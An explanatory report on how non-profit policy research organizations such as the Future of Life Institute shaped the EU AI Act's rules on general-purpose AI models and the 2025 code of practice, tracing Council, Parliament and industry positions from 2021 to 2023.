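# Policy research organizations in the drafting of the EU AI Act and its code of practice

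## The EU's rules on general-purpose AI and who worked on them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software, to systems that pose minimal risk. One chapter instead covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

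The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI was not in the bill that the Commission proposed in 2021. The chapter is short and abstract, so most of its practical content had to come from a separate code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A few non-profit policy research organizations worked on both texts. Six of them come up repeatedly: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI, Interface, the Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain. Their options at any given time depended on the bill's stage in the EU's legislative procedure.

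### How the EU makes a law, and where outsiders come in

In nearly all cases, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then each work out a position on the proposal. It becomes law only if both accept the same text.

Outside groups have the most freedom to shape a law before the Commission has drafted its proposal. Commission officials hold consultations and order studies at this stage, and they can put a group's idea directly into the draft. If they leave it out, someone with a vote has to propose it later. After publishing the proposal, the Commission collects written feedback, which anyone can send and everyone can read. These submissions are a good record of who wanted what and when, but they probably have little influence, since the Commission by then has a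 text to defend.

In the Council, officials from the national governments go through the bill article by article. The presidency, which passes to a different government every six months, chairs the meetings and drafts compromises until ministers adopt a common position, called a general approach. A group that wants a change here has to persuade a national ministry or the presidency, and little of this happens in public.

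Parliament is more open to outside organizations. One or more committees take the bill. A lead negotiator, the rapporteur, writes a draft report, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate over it. Any member may propose amendments in committee, so an outside organization can get its wording considered through one sympathetic member, though the committee and the full chamber must still vote for it.

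Parliament, Council and Commission then settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The negotiators work from a table that sets the three positions side by side, with a column for the compromise. Outsiders can't take part, so they depend on leaked papers, negotiators who are willing to talk, and whatever pressure they can put on governments. Once the negotiators agree, Parliament and Council still vote, but the text hardly changes at that point.

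Anyone who wanted to influence the wording of the 2026 law amending the AI Act had to do so before Parliament adopted its formal first-reading position on 16 June. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, the date given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. In a note on the June document, the European Parliament (2026) states that the position "corresponds to the final legislative act", because Parliament and Council had already reached agreement.

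EU laws leave a lot to be settled after adoption, through guidelines, technical standards, implementing acts (detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states) and, in this case, codes of practice. For GPAI models this later stage was unusually large, and technical knowledge mattered more in it than contacts in Parliament.

### What providers of GPAI models must do

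Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a provider has four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties.
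- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightsholders who have reserved their works against text and data mining.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights and architecture are public, unless the model carries systemic risk.

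According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video from text. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few changes do. Companies outside the EU are covered as soon as they put a model on the EU market.

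Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act uses to mean the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would suggest, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

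The Future of Life Institute, one of the six organizations, runs a website that publishes the text of Article 55, which suggests the institute has close ties to this law. According to its *Article 55* page, a provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article requires little else, and it doesn't specify how many tests are enough, whether an outsider should run them, or how much risk is too much.

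### The code of practice

Lawmakers left those questions to the codes of practice described in Article 56. The AI Office has to "encourage and facilitate" codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risks, a code should identify their types and sources and set out measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability.

Article 56 gave companies and non-profits different standing in the drafting of the code. In paragraph 3, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page reproduces it, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organizations, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The article also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

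Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code, in a process that had more than 1,400 participants by the European Commission's count. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters as "separately authored". The Transparency chapter contains a form on which providers can record the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both chapters are open to every provider of a GPAI model.

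The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It is the longest chapter, and the policy research organizations spent most of their effort on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University summarized how it works (CSET, 2025). A provider must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, compares the estimate with limits it chose itself in advance, and releases the model only if every risk is acceptable. The provider must document all this in a general framework and in a report on each model. CSET regretted that providers publish summaries of these documents only in limited circumstances.

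The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. An earlier count was 26. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

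### What a company gains by signing

The code does not offer a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. Many summaries get this wrong, including CSET's otherwise careful article.

The presumption of conformity comes from following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standardization bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the law treats it as meeting whichever duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Article 53(4) grants this effect to standards just after saying that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until such a standard appears. Article 55 repeats both provisions for models with systemic risk. It was easy to mistake the code for a full substitute for a standard, because the two provisions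 are adjacent and no standard for GPAI models was expected soon when the code came out.

Parliament and Council have since settled the question in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law that came out of the Commission's Digital Omnibus package. They wrote that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same law removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Lawyers had disagreed over whether a code had any legal effect before that approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publishes the result. Providers may rely on a code that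 passes. The general-purpose AI code passed an earlier version of this assessment in August 2025.

So a signatory gets a recognized way to argue that it complies with the law, though the Commission can still find that it doesn't. Signing still has worthwhile practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and they can expect it to trust them more. The AI Office promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission may also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

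A company that doesn't sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and has to argue that those means are adequate. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, because a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of that chapter. CSET pointed out that even for companies that don't sign, the code's text indicates how much depth and rigor officials will expect. This is a large part of why people fought over the wording of a voluntary document.

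### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Trilogue negotiators reach agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary on the code |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the code |
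| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the GPAI duties with fines |

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the GPAI dates.

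### The six organizations

The **Future of Life Institute** (FLI) is the best known of them. A group that included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in the United States in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, and it now does policy work in Washington, California, Brussels and at the UN. Its *About us* page lists two priorities for Europe, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons. FLI began working on the AI Act in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed it.

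**The Future Society** began at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2014 and works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. It followed the Act from its early stages and later took part in the work on the code.

**SaferAI** is a Paris non-profit that Siméon Campos founded in the early 2020s. It specializes in risk management, studying how developers should identify, measure and limit the dangers of a model and how well particular companies do so. It is relevant to this report mostly for its work on the code of practice.

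**Interface**, the oldest of the six, was founded in Berlin in 2008 as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and took its present name in 2024. It covers technology policy broadly, from computer chips to cybersecurity. A week after the code appeared, Interface researchers Soder and Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that the outcome would depend on whether the EU had the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Interface's main contribution to the EU's AI rules also came at the code of practice stage.

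The **Centre for Future Generations**, in Brussels, was also founded in the early 2020s. It studies the long-term effects of fast-moving technologies, including AI, and began working on the EU's AI rules around the time of the code of practice.

**Pour Demain** is a Swiss think tank, founded in 2021, that also works in Brussels. Jimmy Farrell, who led its work on EU AI policy, and Afek Shamir, a fellow there, wrote *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (Farrell and Shamir, 2024). The text appeared on FLI's website in October 2024, as the drafting was getting under way, and explained the new instrument to general readers.

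### The other groups in the field

Rights groups also worked on the AI Act, and there were more of them. Typical examples are European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organizations, and BEUC, the European consumer federation. They were mainly concerned with what authorities and companies do to people with AI, such as face recognition in public places, discrimination in welfare or policing, and unfair treatment of consumers. Organizations of authors and other creators wanted to defend copyright. Most of the six focused on the models themselves, and on what a very capable one might do or help somebody do.

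On its *Policy and Research* page, the Future of Life Institute recommends bringing general-purpose systems into the Act's scope and widening the ban on manipulation to cover harm to society. Many rights groups could also have supported the second recommendation.

Industry associations represent companies. The members of CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, include Amazon and Google, which signed the code, and Meta, which refused. The policy research organizations have no such members, but FLI states on its website that it works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its policy positions.

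Watchdogs such as Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, focus on who gets access to officials and who pays for it. They ask this first about technology companies, but the same questions apply to non-profits that lobby.

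## Getting general-purpose AI into the bill, 2021–2022

The Commission based its April 2021 proposal on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and then has to make it safe for that use. The bill called that use the "intended purpose". A system intended for ranking job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not, because employment was one of eight sensitive areas the bill listed. Whoever sold a high-risk system had to meet the requirements in Chapter 2, which covered risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

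A large language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can write advertisements, translate manuals or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer has in mind. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that such a model is hard to place in any of the bill's risk categories because they are based on purpose. Some of the bill's requirements also assumed a purpose. For example, training data had to suit the people on whom the system would be used, and a developer can't tell who those people are without knowing the use.

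The Commission at first thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings. The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the minutes through freedom of information requests and published them in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), its report on company lobbying over the bill. The Commission's view was coherent, since a model is not a risky product unless somebody puts it to a risky use. But the company responsible for the product is then usually not the one that trained the model.

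### Who should test the model

The 2021 and 2022 drafts used the term general-purpose "systems" rather than models. Because people disagreed about who counted as the provider, this section calls the company that trains the model the developer.

A small firm might sell a CV-ranking tool built on a language model rented from a large American developer. The tool would be high-risk under the bill, so someone would have to test whether it marks down women or applicants with foreign names.

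Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, made the first proposal for how the Act should treat general-purpose AI. Eighteen member states had sent written comments on the opening articles, and on 29 November the presidency circulated a partial compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added Article 52a. Under the article's first paragraph, selling or using a general-purpose system "shall not, by themselves only," bring that system under the Act. Under the second and third, anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, became the provider and took on the provider's duties. The last paragraph applied these rules to open-source systems too.

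Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the Council's text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. This is slightly overstated, because the text still covered a general-purpose model once it was built into a finished product, though it didn't cover the model's developer.

In the example, the hiring firm does all the testing. It can feed the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. It can't inspect the training data, although Chapter 2 sets requirements for that data. If it finds a bias, it can reword its instructions to the model or correct the scores afterwards, but it can't retrain the model. Anything more requires the developer's help, which Article 52a gave the firm no right to receive.

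The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the developer to carry the main duties. The developer would test the model before selling it, and an outside body would check the work. Because the developer would know nothing about the hiring tool, it would have to test for bias in general. It might well find that the model links Muslims with violence, and could correct this once for every customer, but it would be much less likely to find that the model undervalues nurses who took a career break. The hiring firm would therefore still have to test its own product, and FLI's text continued to treat the firm as a provider too.

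France took over the presidency in January 2022 and proposed to share the duties. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the text of 13 May replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. These covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their developers some of the duties. The accompanying recital referred to "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Developers would have assessed themselves, through a procedure called internal control, under less strict rules than those for high-risk systems.

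Under the French text, the developer tests the model, writes down what it found and helps the hiring firm comply. The firm tests the finished tool on CVs. Competent companies would probably divide the work in a similar way without the law. The weakness is that developers only have to cooperate "as appropriate", so if the firm asks what was in the training data, the developer could argue that this is a trade secret.

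National officials discussed the French text in the Council's telecommunications working party on 17 May. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* noted that the French definition, like the Slovenian one, included open-source software. According to the minutes, some member states welcomed the new articles, while others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation". By then the Commission had changed its mind and supported including the concept.

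### The Future of Life Institute's legal text

The Future of Life Institute published its wording two months before the French text, in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). In May it repeated the clauses on general-purpose AI in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), with a longer explanation for readers new to the subject. Both papers give fully worded legal articles with a justification under each, in the form a ministry or a member of Parliament would need to propose them.

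The first clause was a definition for Article 3, which FLI took mostly from the Slovenian recital it opposed. The recital had described general-purpose systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation, and had concluded that they should not count as having an intended purpose. FLI kept the description nearly word for word but changed the conclusion, so that such a system had "multiple intended and unintended purposes". Because the law regulated systems according to their purposes, this change would let it cover general-purpose systems.

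FLI's Article 4a then listed what the developer of a general-purpose system would have to do:

- meet the requirements of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- comply with the rest of Chapter 2 "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess the misuse of the system that it could reasonably foresee;
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including those that turn up in novel uses;
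- register the system in the EU's public database.

Only the first of the Chapter 2 duties was absolute. FLI qualified the others with the phrase "to the fullest extent possible", conceding that a developer can't fully satisfy rules that depend on a use it doesn't know. The concession is reasonable, but it would have made those duties hard to enforce, because a regulator would have had to show that a developer could have done more.

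Article 4b was the most demanding clause. It would have required a notified body (an independent organization that a member state authorizes to inspect products) to take part in assessing the developer's quality management and technical documentation before a general-purpose system went on the market. The Commission's bill did not require this for most high-risk systems, so the seller of a hiring tool, for example, could do its own assessment. FLI was asking for a stricter check on a language model than the bill required for a hiring tool built on it. It argued that inspecting the model once would reduce the burden on the hundreds of companies building on it.

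Article 4c dealt with companies that adapt a model. Anyone who met the conditions in the bill's Article 28, for instance by selling the system under their own name, would become "one of the providers". FLI said it wanted several companies to be able to hold the duties at once. But the clause also made the original developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which a developer's lawyer could have read as exempting the developer whenever a customer put its own brand on the model.

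The March paper went beyond general-purpose AI. Besides the wider ban on manipulation, FLI wanted the Commission to be able to add high-risk uses outside the original eight areas, and cited the consumer federation BEUC as an ally on this point. It asked that EU whistleblower protection cover AI developers, and that companies disclose conflicts of interest in the AI systems that advise their customers. It also wanted the planned AI Board of national authorities to monitor general-purpose systems, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had turned out to be able to do calculations that nobody had expected.

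FLI's case for the new articles relied almost entirely on ordinary arguments and didn't mention human extinction or loss of control over AI. Its main argument, borrowed from ALLAI, an organization for responsible AI, was that if developers had no duties, all the duties would fall on the businesses that use their systems, many of them small and European, which might find those duties impossible to carry out. FLI also argued that a single flaw in a widely used model spreads to every product built on it. Its examples of harm were anti-Muslim bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide.

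In October 2022 civil society groups also took up the point, in a joint letter calling for better protection of people "at the source of the AI value chain", meaning at the developer. They were interested in the developer's duties because they worried about discrimination and redress, the same concerns that had first brought rights groups to the bill.

### What the companies asked for

Google stated its view publicly in April 2022, at a Politico conference it sponsored. Marian Croak, its vice-president in charge of responsible AI, said that the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers "needs to be better distinguished". In practice this meant that a company adapting a model to a high-risk task should be responsible for compliance. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the bill, and the shadow rapporteur Axel Voss also took part.

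Google was blunter in private. Schyns quotes it telling the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In a paper dated 11 July, Google added that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

Microsoft wrote an open letter to the Czech presidency, which took over from France that month. The company thought the law could do without a "specific section" on general-purpose AI, and argued that nobody could comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. OpenAI made a similar case to EU officials in a white paper of September 2022, which *TIME* published the following June. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.

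The technical part of this argument has some force, because nobody can show that training data represents the right population before knowing which population that is. But Microsoft's version claims too much. A developer can protect a model against attack, document its training and measure how often it makes things up without knowing who will use it. FLI had made roughly this distinction when it made Article 15 binding and softened the rest.

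Industry associations and the US government also weighed in against the new articles:

- BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI defied the logic of a risk-based law.
- DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract.
- BSA, a software association that Microsoft helped to create, urged the EU institutions in September to reject the proposals altogether.
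- The US government sent the Czech presidency an unofficial paper the same month, saying that risk-management duties for all developers would be very burdensome and "in some cases impossible".

Both sides claimed to speak for small companies. BSA warned that start-ups would lose access to AI tools. The European Digital SME Alliance, whose members are small technology firms, said that large companies had asked some of them to sign BSA's letter. It advised them not to, arguing that exempting developers would leave the work of compliance to firms like theirs. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Schyns treats its sponsors, which include Google, Microsoft and Meta, as the likely explanation, but the association also pointed out that many European start-ups would themselves fall under the rules. Duties on developers would help start-ups that use another company's model but would also apply to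 those that train their own.

The same split appeared in the amendments that members of Parliament tabled in 2022. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists reused the opening of Slovenia's Article 52a. Members of the liberal Renew group proposed holding developers only to requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the first item on FLI's list. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system whose use was undetermined as high-risk.

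Schyns also counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had reported with 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had 28 of them, BEUC 18, Microsoft 14 and European Digital Rights 11. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the total, and FLI was not among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings. The figures are rough, because only the lead and shadow negotiators had to report meetings, some did so only after the Observatory contacted them, and assistants, who do much of the drafting, report nothing. They also cover AI in general, so they don't show who discussed general-purpose models. No such figures exist for the Council.

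### The Council's position of December 2022

The Czech presidency reached a compromise by postponing the decision on how the requirements would apply to general-purpose AI. The Council of the European Union's general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gives general-purpose AI its own title near the beginning of the bill. Under Article 4b, certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission adopted an implementing act specifying how developers should meet them. The Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment, and the act would have to take account of technical feasibility and the market. The Council noted that this procedure would leave member states the "final say". Further implementing acts could set out how developers should cooperate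 with the companies building on their systems, in particular what information they should hand over.

For the hiring firm this was better than Article 52a, since its supplier now had duties under the law. But the law didn't specify which tests the supplier had to run. The firm might also have lost its supplier. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission told Google that a developer could be exempt if it stated that nobody could use its system for high-risk purposes, so a cautious developer would have banned hiring tools in its terms.

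FLI got general-purpose AI into the bill and got developers recognized as having duties. It did not get requirements that applied directly, and the Council's account of the compromise does not mention the notified body FLI had asked for. Microsoft failed to keep a separate section on general-purpose AI out of the bill. Google had complained about the burden on developers, and the Council left the size of that burden undecided.

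Schyns called this kicking the can down the road by at least a year and a half, and counted it as a win for the large technology companies. Her documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that the companies caused the delay. She partly concedes this when she writes that the Council's secrecy makes it difficult to establish how the lobbying worked. Governments had their own reasons to hesitate over rules for a technology that few of their officials had used. Her forecast that strict obligations for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to come out of the trilogues was wrong, since Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act impose such obligations.

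### Moving early

The member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the compromise on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December, before they had time to react. Almost everything described in this section therefore happened before the general public had any opinion about language models.

In the spring of 2022, some officials, a few companies and a handful of non-profits were interested in who should test a language model. This helped the groups already at work, because a short paper with usable legal text could get a careful reading. FLI could also present its case as a matter of fairness to small firms, which would have been harder in 2023, when its open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was making headlines. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission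 official who did most to draft the Act, later complained that ChatGPT had put lawmakers under "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". His complaint is a fair argument for settling such questions before a panic.

Working early also helps under this procedure. If Article 52a had survived until December 2022, the Council would have entered the trilogues with a mandate to exempt developers. Instead, its mandate included some duties for them, however vague. The shared numbering of Articles 4a to 4c doesn't show whether FLI's papers contributed to this, since FLI itself wrote in May that the French presidency was considering moving the provision to 4a.

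Groups that move early risk looking eccentric. In November 2022, Politico profiled FLI as a lobby group backed by Elon Musk that had come to Brussels to save humanity from dangerous AI. It reported that the institute had become effective on some of the most disputed parts of the bill, but also that there was worry that a group preoccupied with unlikely catastrophes would distract lawmakers from problems AI was already causing. This was a fair criticism of FLI's wider outlook, and many rights groups shared it. But it fits the 2022 amendments badly, because a developer complying with them would have spent much of its time on bias, security and documentation. The critics could still object that lawmakers have limited attention, and that time spent on language models left less for police use of face recognition.

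The other risk is writing law for a technology that is about to change. FLI defined general-purpose AI by whether a system could do several different tasks, and its own example was a program that recognizes both skin cancer and potholes. Read literally, Article 4b would have required the maker of such a program to go to a notified body. FLI also listed AlphaStar, which plays a single computer game, among its leading examples of general-purpose AI. None of the 2022 texts had a threshold to separate the few very large models from other multi-task systems, and the Council's definition had the same problem. When Parliament wrote its own rules in 2023, it targeted foundation models and put their requirements directly in the legal text.

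## Supplying amendments to the European Parliament, 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council had nearly finished its text, but Parliament was still working on its own. For about five months, a small group of people in Parliament could write new rules for language models. Anyone who wanted to help them had to supply usable material within weeks.

The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the bill, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They negotiated with the shadow rapporteurs and relied on advisers such as Kai Zenner, who ran the office of Axel Voss, a member of the centre-right European People's Party. Members had already tabled thousands of amendments, which the negotiators merged, article by article, into compromise texts.

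One such text is the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a working draft dated 14 April. Many clauses in Article 28, on who counts as a provider, carry the numbers of the amendments they came from, but the new Article 28b, on what the draft calls "foundational models", has none. The negotiators' offices probably wrote Article 28b from scratch. If so, knowing those offices in early 2023 helped a group much more than having had its wording tabled in 2022.

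The Next Web reported in April that the committee hoped for a common position by the 26th. The committees voted on 11 May, according to Inside Privacy. On 14 June, the full chamber adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### The attempt to make chatbots high-risk

The rapporteurs began with a simpler proposal than Article 28b. In March 2023 they proposed classifying AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. His objection was reasonable, because a chatbot that drafts birthday invitations would have had to meet the same requirements as a system that ranks job applicants.

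Companies lobbied hard against the idea. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had four. Two-thirds of the year's registered meetings were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green shadow rapporteur, told the watchdog that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", while Microsoft's ethics staff argued for voluntary commitments.

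Parliament then dropped the high-risk label and wrote separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. The timing is consistent with this, but the rapporteurs needed votes from Voss's group, so his objection would have been a problem for them anyway. Microsoft also told the Commission in March that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Article 28b regulated the technology, so Microsoft can't have been satisfied with it.

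### The pause letter and Parliament's reply

On 22 March FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By mid-April it had more than 26,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included both rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs from five political groups, so FLI's letter had reached nearly everyone negotiating the bill. They shared some of FLI's concerns but rejected "some of its more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a world summit.

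The letter probably was not the source of Article 28b. The working draft with that article is dated three days before the reply and marks changes from an earlier version, and members had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The letter may have helped the negotiators justify adding a whole new article at a late stage, and they agreed in the reply with its "core message" about the need for political attention. It can't have supplied much of the content, since most of Article 28b concerns testing, data and paperwork.

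One provision in the working draft does resemble the letter's further request for tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The draft required the planned AI Office to "record and monitor known instances of large training runs". It defined these as runs that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no number and left the AI Office to issue guidelines on the threshold. No duty in the draft's Article 28b depended on this threshold.

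### The brief from AI Now, DAIR and Mozilla

A different group of critics published a policy brief the same month. Its lead authors were Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies; Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. By the Mozilla Foundation's count, 57 institutions and individuals signed the brief.

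The brief mainly argued that the law should cover a model's development as well as its use, because some harms originate in the model and companies building on it can't repair them. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, the brief also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer", narrow tests that could become a box-ticking exercise, and a definition limited to chatbots.

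Parliament's text matched the paper's recommendations on the first two points. Article 28b put duties on developers before release, and they could not have avoided these by forbidding high-risk applications in their terms of use. The paper recommended the Council's broad definition, but Parliament's working draft excluded "simple multi-purpose AI systems". Kak wanted the law to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, an approach the negotiators were abandoning. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained afterwards that Parliament's position was much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems.

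The brief probably came too late to change the definition, since Article 28b was already in a revised draft by mid-April. But it made rules for developers harder to dismiss as a preoccupation of people worried about extinction. Gebru and her co-authors were among the best-known critics of that outlook, yet they agreed with FLI about who should carry the duties.

### What Article 28b required

The adopted text, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), had no size threshold. It applied to every provider of a foundation model, whether the provider sold the model by itself, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence.

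Parliament's version required the provider to identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and to document any it could not mitigate. In 2022 FLI had asked for something narrower, an assessment of foreseeable misuse. The AI Now-led brief was closer to Parliament's version because it covered harms that arise without misuse of the model.

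Article 28b required the model to reach "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. FLI and some liberal members had asked for requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system or shut it down. Somebody who knew that research must have suggested the term, though the text doesn't show who. The article did not define it, and there was no accepted way to measure it.

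The working draft had required independent experts to take part both in managing risks and in evaluating the model. The adopted text made their involvement only an example, with the wording "appropriate methods such as", so a provider could argue that its own staff were enough. The notified body, the official inspector that FLI had wanted since 2022, appears in neither version of the article.

**Data.** Providers had to apply data governance to any dataset they used, in particular by checking whether its sources were suitable and unbiased. The AI Now-led brief had also called for developers to be accountable for the data they use.

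The provider would have had to reduce energy use and waste, and build the model so that its energy consumption could be measured. The duty to reduce consumption would have applied only once technical standards existed. Neither the April draft nor FLI's 2022 list included such duties, but critics of large language models, including Gebru, had complained about the models' energy use for years.

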